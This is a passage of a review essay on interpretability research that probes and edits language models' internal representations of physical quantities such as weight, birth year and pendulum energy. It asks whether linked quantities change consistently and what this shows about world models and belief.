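| The weight follows the length | 1.25 kg/litre | 56 kg | 56 kg |
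| Nothing else changes | 1.25 kg/litre | 7 kg | 56 kg |
| Every number doubles | 2.5 kg/litre | 14 kg | 112 kg |
| The density falls instead | 0.16 kg/litre | 7 kg | 7 kg |

The last response is consistent even though the weight didn't change, because a 44 cm ball can weigh 7 kg if it is hollow. A researcher who checked only for a factor of eight would wrongly call it a contradiction. This response would be less likely if the prompt specified a solid ball of a particular material. Unrelated facts, such as the weight of a second object in the same prompt, should not change.

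The result also depends on where the researcher reads the weight. Suppose she changes the length by adding αu to an activation. If she then applies a linear weight probe with coefficients w to that same activation, the estimate changes by α(w · u), whatever the model does next. This only measures how much u and w overlap. To learn whether the model itself connects length to weight, she has to read the weight from a later layer or from the model's answer.

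The exact factor of eight is useful because a model could connect length to weight without using the geometry. Small man-made objects that people lift are typically denser than large ones, so an object twice as long as another tends to weigh less than eight times as much. A model that only reproduced this tendency would raise the weight less than eightfold when the length was doubled.

### Shifting Karl Popper's birth year

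Heinzerling and Inui tried such edits on facts about people and places. Their PLS method gives several directions for each property, and they edited along one direction at a time, using 80 values of α spanning the range found in the training examples. They made each edit in five neighbouring layers, centred about 30% of the way through the model, at the end of the name and at up to three nearby tokens. Editing several layers helps because later layers can partly undo a change made in only one.

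Without an edit, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 correctly answers that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Increasingly strong edits along one of the birth-year directions changed the answer to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. Edits in the opposite direction changed it to 1882 and 1880. The rank correlation between the edit strength α and the answer was 0.98, but equal increases in α moved the answer by between 0 and 44 years.

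The direction that PLS ranks first did slightly worse, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Moderate edits towards earlier years gave 1619, but stronger ones gave later years, 1888 and 1815. The best direction for reading a quantity is therefore not always the best for changing it.

Population changed even less evenly. The model's answer for the population of the German town of Zittau was 40,000 without an edit and 12,000 after the strongest downward edit. Upward edits soon raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model produces these numbers because they are common in text as the populations of China and the Earth. Despite these jumps, the rank correlation was again 0.98.

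For each property, they then repeated the edits on 100 people or places they had not used to find the directions. In the same model, the average rank correlations were 0.84 for birth years, 0.88 for elevation and 0.90 for the start of a career, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

### Lawful consequence or leakage?

Heinzerling and Inui also applied the edit for one property while asking the model about another. Edits along the birth-year direction changed the stated year of death, with an average rank correlation of 0.68. The table compares the average effect on the intended property with the average side effect on others.

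| Model | Intended property | Other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the longitude and population scores above because its reported spread is only 0.07, so the size of the gap in the larger model is uncertain.

Side effects of an edit can be correct. Popper lived to 92, so if he had been born in 1929 and lived as long, he would have died in 2021. His lifespan could also change, but he can't have died before he was born, so his true year of death, 1994, is possible with a birth year of 1957 but not 2012. The correlation of 0.68 could come from death years that keep the lifespan constant or from ones that make it negative. Keeping it constant would also be a problem under the strongest edit, because the model would have to state that Popper died in 2104.

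Latitude and population are a harder case. Heinzerling and Inui note that the two are correlated because more people live in the northern hemisphere, but moving a town north would not increase its population. If a model hasn't learned an obscure town's population, it could reasonably use latitude as a weak clue, so a small change in its population estimate would make sense when latitude is edited. If the model has learned the town's population, the same change would be leakage.

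A person's birth year has no such connection to a town's longitude, so if the birth-year direction changes the longitude the model gives for a town, the effect can only be leakage. The table's averages include pairs like this one. For the larger Llama, the side effects had a spread of 0.18 around their average of 0.58, so few pairs can have had effects close to zero. Much of the total must therefore be leakage, even if some of the change in death years reflects their real connection to birth years.

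Heinzerling and Inui think that the smaller Llama may have a general scale from small to large, with the question determining whether it represents years, metres or people. The larger one may combine such a scale with more specific directions. Their results don't show how a shared scale would work. An edit that adds 100 years to a birth date might add 100 metres to a town's elevation, or 1,000 metres because elevations vary more, and either change would be wrong for a real town.

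Comparing the result with another kind of date would help separate the two explanations. A researcher could apply the birth-year direction to a person's name and ask for the year of death, then apply it to a town's name and ask when the town was founded. Both answers are years, but only the year of death is systematically related to a birth year. If both answers shifted by about the same amount, the change in death years would probably be leakage too.

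### When one fact changes another

Researchers can also change a fact by training the model on it, then check whether related facts change. Peng, An and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 models in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*. They first compared the scores a model gives to possible next words in two prompts, such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". They replaced X with about 10,000 different words and used half of them to fit a linear map from the city scores to the country scores. The map has a weight for each city-country pair, such as Paris and France.

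They then fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on single facts. If the model learns that someone lives in Shanghai, it should also answer that the person lives in China. The table shows how well the linear map predicted the scores for other words and how often the new fact carried over correctly.

| Link | Correlation of predicted and actual scores | Largest weight is on the correct answer | New fact carries over | Random baseline |
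|---|---|---|---|---|
| City to country | 0.89 | 42% | 54% | 1% |
| X + 1 to X + 2 | 0.93 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| CEO to company | 0.55 | 9% | 4% | 1% |

The arithmetic case is the closest to linked quantities, and it failed completely. If X + 1 is 5, X + 2 must be 6. The model tended to answer 5, because the map's largest weights connect each number to itself. So the second quantity changed with the first, but to the wrong value. The correct number had one of the three largest weights half the time, which suggests the model has some trace of the right relation.

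Wrong weights also predicted particular errors with places. After learning that someone lived in Indianapolis, the model tended to place the person in India. The weight connecting Indianapolis to India was 0.15, compared with −0.05 for the USA. Peng and colleagues attribute such links to superficial similarity between the words. A change therefore carries over reliably only when the two sets of scores are strongly correlated and the weights match the facts.

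To find out where the links come from, Peng and colleagues replaced almost everything between the model's word vectors and its output with an average and one feedforward block. They trained this small network on 1,024 matching statements about cities and countries. New facts carried over in 98% of cases, but in only 23% when the training statements paired the cities with the wrong countries. The word vectors for Paris and France evidently contain much of what the network needs to connect them. The vectors for numbers helped far less, and new facts carried over in only 9% of cases in the equivalent test with X + 1 and X + 2.

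These results concern what a model learns from fine-tuning rather than what it calculates during one run. They are still a useful warning for interventions on quantities, because two numbers can change together almost perfectly without satisfying the rule that connects them.

### A readable energy that the model ignores

A physical formula can be solved for any of its quantities, but a model may calculate in only one direction. A pendulum's energy follows from its angle θ and its angular speed ω. For a pendulum of unit length and mass, the formula is

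E = ½ω² − g cos θ

where g is the strength of gravity. A network that receives θ and ω can use them to predict the pendulum's next position and speed, so it doesn't need the energy. A probe may be able to read the energy anyway.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested whether such networks use the energy. Most of their networks have fewer than 100,000 parameters and process numbers, not text. The test works as follows:

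1. Fit a ridge probe for the energy to a hidden layer and take its direction.
2. Choose two states of the pendulum with different energies, a target and a donor.
3. Run the network on the target, but replace the part of its activation along the energy direction with the donor's.
4. Repeat this for many pairs and correlate the change in the output with the difference in energy.

A correlation near 1 means that the output follows the donor's energy. Liao and Cao calculated this correlation first for the network's ordinary prediction of the next state. They then calculated it for a small extra network trained to predict the energy, or something that depends on it, from the same activations. In the pendulum test, the extra network predicted how far the pendulum would swing. They ran the same test on other systems and on Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter model of fluid flow trained by another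 team.

| System | Quantity | R² of the probe | Effect on next state | Effect on extra network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Body attracted to a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Planet | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Fluid flow (Poseidon-B) | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective decides whether a model uses a quantity. The last column is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the original network is the same in both tests, and a new network trained to output the energy will naturally depend on the direction that encodes it. Their wave result is better support because it compares networks with different training. A probe could read the wave's energy with an R² of only 0.13 from a network trained to predict the next state,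 compared with 0.99 from a network trained to predict the energy.

The values near zero also need caution, because the test follows only one coordinate of the predicted state. A pendulum with more energy should move faster in whichever direction it is already moving. If movement to the right counts as positive, extra energy should increase the velocity in some pairs and decrease it in others. These effects could cancel, so a network that used the energy correctly might score close to zero. A better test would calculate the energy from the predicted position and speed, then check whether it matches the donor's.

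A second reason for caution is that a network may store the same quantity in several directions, so replacing one leaves the others intact. In networks that predict the energy, widening the hidden layer from 16 to 64 numbers reduced the effect of the edit from 0.70 to 0.19, while the probe's R² stayed at 0.98. In networks that predict the pendulum's next state, Liao and Cao replaced up to 16 directions at once and still found no effect.

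Momentum gave a different result. When two bodies on a spring have equal masses, their total momentum is a simple sum of their velocities, which the network outputs, so replacing the momentum changed the output directly. Liao and Cao report a score of −1.02, but they define the score as a correlation, which can't be below −1. The score rose to 0.60 when they had the network output a nonlinear function of the momentum instead. They take this as proof that the form of the output matters, but a network that outputs a function of the momentum has to use the momentum.

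Despite these problems, it is plausible that the pendulum network does not use the energy, just as Liu and colleagues' orbit model with a context of two positions may never use the length of the ellipse. Replacing the pendulum's energy but not its speed also makes the activation inconsistent, since the two no longer satisfy the formula. A network that relies on the speed can continue as before.

A failed intervention doesn't prove that a model lacks the relation, because the model may use it in only one direction. Researchers should therefore edit each quantity in turn. If changing the speed changes the energy in later layers but changing the energy doesn't change the speed, the model probably calculates energy from speed. A language model might likewise use a ball's diameter to estimate its weight, but not the reverse.

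### Does a change follow the direction of a law?

*Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* (Buehler, 2026) examines how a small version of Gemma 4 handles laws about materials, such as the law that a metal gets stronger as its grains get smaller. The study distinguishes between what a researcher can read from the activations and what controls the model's answers.

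Reading the activations was fairly successful. Buehler used two methods to find the words that the activations favour for 50 descriptions of materials. Even without the words that would give the answer away, the lists were enough to identify 9 of 10 families of mechanisms in a blind test. In a separate set of 72 prompts, activations for the same mechanism lay close together, but comparing the numbers in the prompts explained this pattern equally well, so it isn't clear evidence of physical knowledge.

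Buehler therefore compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the physical input went up or down. The prompts also stated a law, and Buehler tested whether the change in the activations followed it. In 40 of the 60 laws, the output rises or falls as the input rises, and in the rest it doesn't depend on the input. The activations changed in the right direction for 39 of those 40 laws, whereas guessing would get about 20 right. Controls based only on the wording were close to chance.

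Buehler edited the activations in both directions in 12 further cases, and the probability of the physically correct answer rose or fell as intended every time. Copying activations between prompts with opposite outcomes also shifted the answer, even when the prompts involved different mechanisms or used different answer formats.

This is better evidence than a probe's R², because the edits changed the model's answers. However, an edit that works across different mechanisms may carry only a conclusion, such as "it increases", and not the law that implies it. The prompts also included the laws, so the model didn't have to recall them. The results cover only the direction of a change, and a model could correctly predict that smaller grains make a metal stronger but still be wrong about how much stronger.

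### Has anyone measured the size of the change?

No published study appears to have changed one quantity inside a language model and checked whether a linked quantity changed as a physical formula predicts. When Tehenan and colleagues edited spatial layouts inside a model, it named a different relation, but the layouts contained no distances. Kantamneni and colleagues came closer with their spring models, whose predictions changed accordingly when they altered the internal time step, but those transformers were not trained on text.

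Methods for changing physical quantities inside a model also exist outside language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* found directions for speed in models that control robots and used such directions to change the robots' behaviour. *Physics Steering* (Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports control over concepts in a large model of physical systems.

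Liao and Cao's pendulum offers a way to check the size. At the highest point of the swing, the speed is zero, so the energy determines the angle:

θ_max = arccos(−E/g)

By this formula, an extra unit of energy increases the angle by 1/(g sin θ_max), which is at least 1/g. When Liao and Cao replaced the energy, the predicted angle rose by 0.089 per unit. If they used the usual g of 9.8, the angle should have risen by at least 0.10, so the change was slightly too small. If they set g to 1, it should have risen by at least 1, so the change was less than a tenth of what it should have been. They don't state the value of g clearly or make this comparison, and they may have rescaled the energy. The extra network also produces the angle, so even a perfect match would not show that the original network uses the energy.

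For language models, the easiest place to start would be the answers that Heinzerling and Inui have already recorded. For each strength of the birth-year edit, they have the birth and death years that the model gives. Plotting the change in death year against the change in birth year would give a slope of 1 if the model keeps the lifespan fixed and 0 if the death year doesn't change. It would also show for how many people the model gives a death year earlier than the birth year.

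The bowling ball allows a stricter test. A researcher could make several small edits to its length, since large ones can produce absurd answers, as they did for Zittau. On logarithmic scales, the ball's weight should change three times as much as its length and its surface area twice as much, while its density stays the same. If the model were using only a general scale from small to large, the edits would be unlikely to produce all three results.

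## What do agreement and mismatch show about a coherent world model?

Suppose a researcher increased the length of a bowling ball in a language model's internal representations, and the represented weight, surface area and density all responded correctly. Whether this would show that the language model has a world model depends on the definition of "world model", which researchers disagree about.

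### Three standards for a world model

The loosest standard for a world model is that a simple probe can read the state of the world from a network's activations. *From Tokens to States* (2026) adopts this standard, and its main example is a transformer trained only on the moves of Othello games. A linear probe can read the board from the activations with over 99% accuracy, and the paper concludes that the world model is in the activations. It counts Gurnee and Tegmark's map of places as another case.

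Li, Viégas and Wattenberg start from the same idea, which they express as an equation:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here w is the state of the world, α turns it into text, f₁ is the part of the network that produces the activation, and g is a simple function such as a linear probe. φ gives a simplified description of the world, such as an object's weight. The equation holds if the weight read from the activation equals the object's actual weight.

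Many uninteresting networks satisfy this equation, so the definition includes further conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result, and "emergent" only if no simple function of the output does. It is "causal" if the simplified description also determines some aspect of the output. The paper's example is a network that another team trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing that neuron at 1 made the network write positive text, and fixing it at 0 produced negative text.

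Some impressive probes fail the causal condition. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games. Each model played Black against opponents that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply, and every model made illegal moves. One opponent chose the moves that made a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. This should have provoked many illegal replies if the models relied on the board that the probe reads. Against all 12 models trained on random games, it succeeded less often than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board read by the probe has no causal role in most of their models. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) mentions a similar concern that language models may be unable to use the representations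 they build from a prompt.

Vafa and colleagues hold the third standard, that a world model must guide what the network learns about new tasks. They object that when several descriptions of the world are readable from the same activations, a probe can't show which one the network uses. In Othello, for example, one can describe a disc by its colour or by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. The two descriptions are equivalent, but linear probes give different results for them.

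The second and third standards differ mainly in where to look for a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg look inside the network because a system without one can still make good predictions. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but they would not call the table a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues look at behaviour because the internals of large networks are hard to understand and may not reflect what the network does with new data.

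### What a consistency test adds

None of these standards explicitly requires linked quantities to agree. Perfect estimates would agree anyway, but approximate ones may not. For example, a bowling ball might have a volume of 5.6 litres, a mass of 7 kg and a density of 1.25 kg per litre. Estimates of 5 litres, 6 kg and 1.2 kg per litre are all too low, but they describe a possible ball. Estimates of 5 litres, 7 kg and 1 kg per litre can't all be true of the same object, even though the mass is exactly right. R² is calculated separately for each quantity, so it can't distinguish these cases. The consistency residual is 0 in the first case and about 0.15 in the second.

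A model can store many individual facts without capturing how they are linked. *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs* reports mixed results on whether models represent the structure behind operations such as addition and multiplication, although they store a good deal of information about the numbers themselves.

The conditions for a learned and an emergent world model also apply to consistency. To show that a model has learned a relation, a researcher would have to find closer agreement in its activations than the same probes find in the input. The emergent condition is harder to meet in experiments that ask about each quantity in a separate prompt. Separate prompts stop ridge probes from agreeing automatically, but a model about to state a ball's weight has to represent the weight, so reading it there is unsurprising. Reading the ball's density from a prompt that asks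 about something else would be more interesting.

Linked quantities could also provide a way to test the third standard without probes. A 5-litre block that weighs 10 kg and a 5-litre block with a density of 2 kg per litre have the same volume and weight. A model that has learned a new task, such as judging which shelves can hold a block, from a few examples should treat the two descriptions alike.

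### From agreement to coherence

Agreement can be evidence of a coherent world model because separately stored quantities would have unrelated errors. If a model's estimates of an object's mass, volume and density are wrong but the mass still equals the density times the volume, the estimates probably come from a single representation of the object. This inference is reasonable only after the researcher has excluded several other explanations.

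Agreement between ridge probes fitted to the same activations is not evidence of a coherent world model, because such probes satisfy a linear relation whatever the model is like.

Entanglement is more troublesome because it can make estimates appear to obey a physical law. Suppose the mass estimate picks up some volume and the volume estimate picks up some mass. A wardrobe is larger and heavier than most household objects, so both estimates will be too high. The errors will largely cancel in the residual, and the two estimates will seem consistent with a correct density estimate. A beach ball is large but light, so its mass estimate will be too high and its volume estimate too low, and these errors will add up. Agreement is therefore good evidence against entanglement for objects like beach balls, but not for objects like wardrobes.

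Word statistics can also produce agreement, because people write about a world in which masses, volumes and densities fit together. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that counts of which words appear together already contain a rough linear model of many relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals. They say it would take more work to show that Llama 2 learned its map of places in their sense, and Barenholtz's results with static word embeddings support their caution. But word statistics undermine only the claim that the network built the relation, not the claim that its representations are coherent. Static vectors would be coherent too if the estimates from them agreed closely, even for beach balls.

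For moving bodies, the input may contain the whole state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a theorem by Floris Takens. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive measurements of one quantity are enough to reconstruct the state of a system described by n numbers, up to a smooth distortion. A weight on a spring is described by two numbers, its position and velocity, so five successive positions are generally enough. A network that merely copied its last five inputs could therefore pass a consistency test that left out the comparison with the raw input.

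Invented objects are a good way to test whether a model relies on word statistics. If a text describes a 5-litre block of lead, the model can't have learned the block's weight, about 57 kg, from the words that usually appear near "lead". A correct internal estimate would suggest that the model combined the volume with the density. But that is only one calculation, and the model might still fail to infer the volume from the weight.

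### From mismatch to incoherence

Contradictory estimates don't prove that a model lacks a coherent world model, because a residual tests the model and the probes together, and the probes may be at fault. Researchers can account for random probe errors by calculating how much disagreement they should cause. Systematic errors, such as a probe underestimating the weight of every heavy object, are more easily mistaken for a contradiction in the model.

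A mismatch can also arise because the estimates come from different layers. A network computes in steps, so a derived quantity may appear in a later layer than the quantities it depends on. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a similar pattern in work on true and false sentences, where probes work better in later layers as the sentences become logically more complex. To judge "A and B", a model might first judge A and B separately. If it calculates density from mass and volume in the same way, a density estimate from a middle layer could be meaningless even though the mass and volume estimates are already accurate. A mismatch is more serious if it persists in the layers where all three estimates are accurate.

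Some disagreements come from using several models that are each valid in their own area. Physics students treat gravity as constant when they calculate the path of a ball, but as weakening with distance when they calculate the orbit of a satellite. At a height of 400 km the two methods differ by about 11%, but this doesn't mean the students are confused. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "local" if it works only for some states of the world, and they suspect that this is the most researchers can hope to find in general-purpose systems. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2014) makes a similar point about a weight on a string. One can treat the weight as a point, a rigid body or an elastic one, and the string as a fixed distance or as a flexible object that can tangle, and it is hard to choose the right simplification.

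Local models could justify a mismatch between estimates from two contexts if each estimate is accurate in its own context, but they do little to justify contradictory estimates about the same ball in the same sentence.

Finally, a model may keep only what its task requires. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) illustrates this with a text about objects in boxes. Someone who only has to count the objects in each box can forget which objects they are, but then can't work out where everything will be after one of them, such as a key, moves to another box.

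In an experiment by Li, Cao and Cheung, a language model reads about a row of containers with objects inside and lists the actions that would produce a required arrangement. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 succeeded in 3% of cases with two solved examples in the prompt and in 88% after fine-tuning. They then trained small neural networks as probes on the activation from which the model predicts its next action. The table shows the scores for this model, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

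| What the probe reads | With examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own location in the row | 17 | 98 |
| Where the next object to handle is | 18 | 92 |
| Which objects are within reach | 44 | 91 |
| Which object to handle next | 12 | 80 |
| The names of the containers | 21 | 18 |
| The contents of every container | 4 | 8 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the scores for information that helps the model choose an action, but hardly changed the scores for a full description of the world. In another version, where the model had to paint some of the objects, probes could read whether a nearby object was not yet a given colour, but they still could not read the colours of all the objects.

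The contents of the containers were missing from one activation rather than from the model as a whole. At the tokens where the text mentions an object, a probe could identify the object's container with a score of 96, and the model can retrieve information from earlier tokens through attention. Li, Cao and Cheung caution that their probes do not show whether the model uses the information.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) tests more directly whether agents use the information they store. Its agents store what they know in explicit programs instead of activations. These programs also discard observations after extracting what the task needs. Hiding parts of the stored information lowered the agents' success rate by up to 36 percentage points.

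A probe returns a number even for a quantity that the model doesn't represent, so a mismatch between linked quantities may reflect a missing quantity instead of a contradiction. For example, some of Liu and colleagues' orbit models don't need the length of the ellipse, so they may not represent it. Researchers should therefore call a mismatch a contradiction only if the probes can read each quantity well on its own.

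### People's intuitive physics is inconsistent too

Another reply to the argument from mismatch is that people also contradict themselves about physics, yet few would conclude that people have no model of the world. Davis and Marcus collected many examples while arguing against the theory that people predict physical events mainly by running an accurate mental simulation, much like the physics software in a video game.

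In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologist Daniel Schwartz asked people about two glasses of the same height, one narrow and one wide, filled with water to the same level. They had to say which glass must tilt further before the water pours out. Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong. People who imagined tilting the glasses did much better.

The width, the water level and the pouring angle are linked by geometry. As long as the water still covers the bottom of the glass, it starts to pour when

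tan(angle) = (height of glass − height of water) / (half the width)

If two glasses are 10 cm tall and filled to 8 cm, one 6 cm wide has to tilt by about 34° before it pours, and one 10 cm wide by only about 22°. People apparently have access to this relation between width and tilt when they imagine the movement, but not when they answer directly.

The form of the answer can have a similar effect. When researchers asked people to draw the path of a swinging weight after someone cuts its string, many drew the wrong general shape. People were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch the weight.

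Experience does not always help. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson, a regular scuba diver, once jumped off a boat wearing her weight belt and carrying two more, and sank to the bottom of the harbour. She knew her own belt left her only just buoyant, but did not connect this with the extra weight until she was in the water.

These cases refute the claim that any contradiction rules out a world model, but they don't support the claim that a language model with contradictory estimates has one. Davis and Marcus conclude that simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about physics. They think people also rely on simple rules, such as that an object in a closed container stays there. If they are right, people can reason about physics without a single coherent simulation, which suggests that language models might too.

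Supporters of the simulation theory can attribute some human errors to noise. In one study that Davis and Marcus describe, people's predictions about falling towers of blocks fitted a simulation with correct physics and slightly uncertain block positions. Defending a language model by blaming probe errors is a similar argument with the same weakness. Noise can explain scattered answers, but it is a poor explanation for 19 out of 20 people getting the same question wrong.

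The comparison is also limited because the experiments recorded what people said and did, which doesn't show whether their internal estimates conflict or only their answers do. There is also plenty of independent evidence that people have a workable model of everyday physics, since most can pour a drink without spilling it. For a language model, that kind of evidence has to come from interventions and new tasks.

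### Is coherence a condition for belief?

Some philosophers argue that coherence is part of what makes something a belief at all. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation of truth should meet before researchers call it belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things that the model should know.
- Coherence: it is close to logically consistent, and it doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence.
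- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

A model should believe "the cup is to the right of the dog" as strongly as "the dog is to the left of the cup". If the two statements got very different values, it would be unclear what the model believes about the cup. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that isolated "beliefs" that don't fit together would not really be beliefs.

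They present the conditions together because each is too weak alone. In earlier work, they examined probes that another team had trained to identify true sentences. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40–60% accurate once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A method based mainly on coherence was also fragile. Many properties other than truth are coherent, such as being believed by most Westerners. Estimates of linked quantities have the same problem, because they can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

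This account is hard to apply to linked quantities, partly because an estimate isn't a belief. A direction in the activations that tracks weight doesn't show that the model takes "a bowling ball weighs 7 kg" to be true. To test the model's beliefs, a researcher would need a reliable probe for truth, and could then check whether the sentences the probe marks as true give a consistent weight, volume and density.

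It is also unclear how coherent a model's representations must be to count as beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree, because people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, but they give no threshold. A consistency residual measures the degree, but without a threshold it doesn't show whether a mismatch of 40% is too large for a belief.

Another objection to uniformity is that it depends partly on researchers' tools. Suppose a model stores facts about weight differently from facts about geography, and researchers later discover how to find both. The model would then come closer to having beliefs, even though it had not changed. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this because they want to know when it is useful to treat a representation as a belief.

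The most basic objection is that a belief may not need an internal representation. Decision theorists, for example, traditionally infer people's beliefs from their choices. Herrmann and Levinstein replied in 2024 that this works badly for language models, which had little behaviour to interpret and no clear preferences, whereas researchers can examine their activations in full. Their point about behaviour is weaker now that many language models act as agents. If beliefs depend only on behaviour, a mismatch between two probes matters only when it affects what the model says or does.
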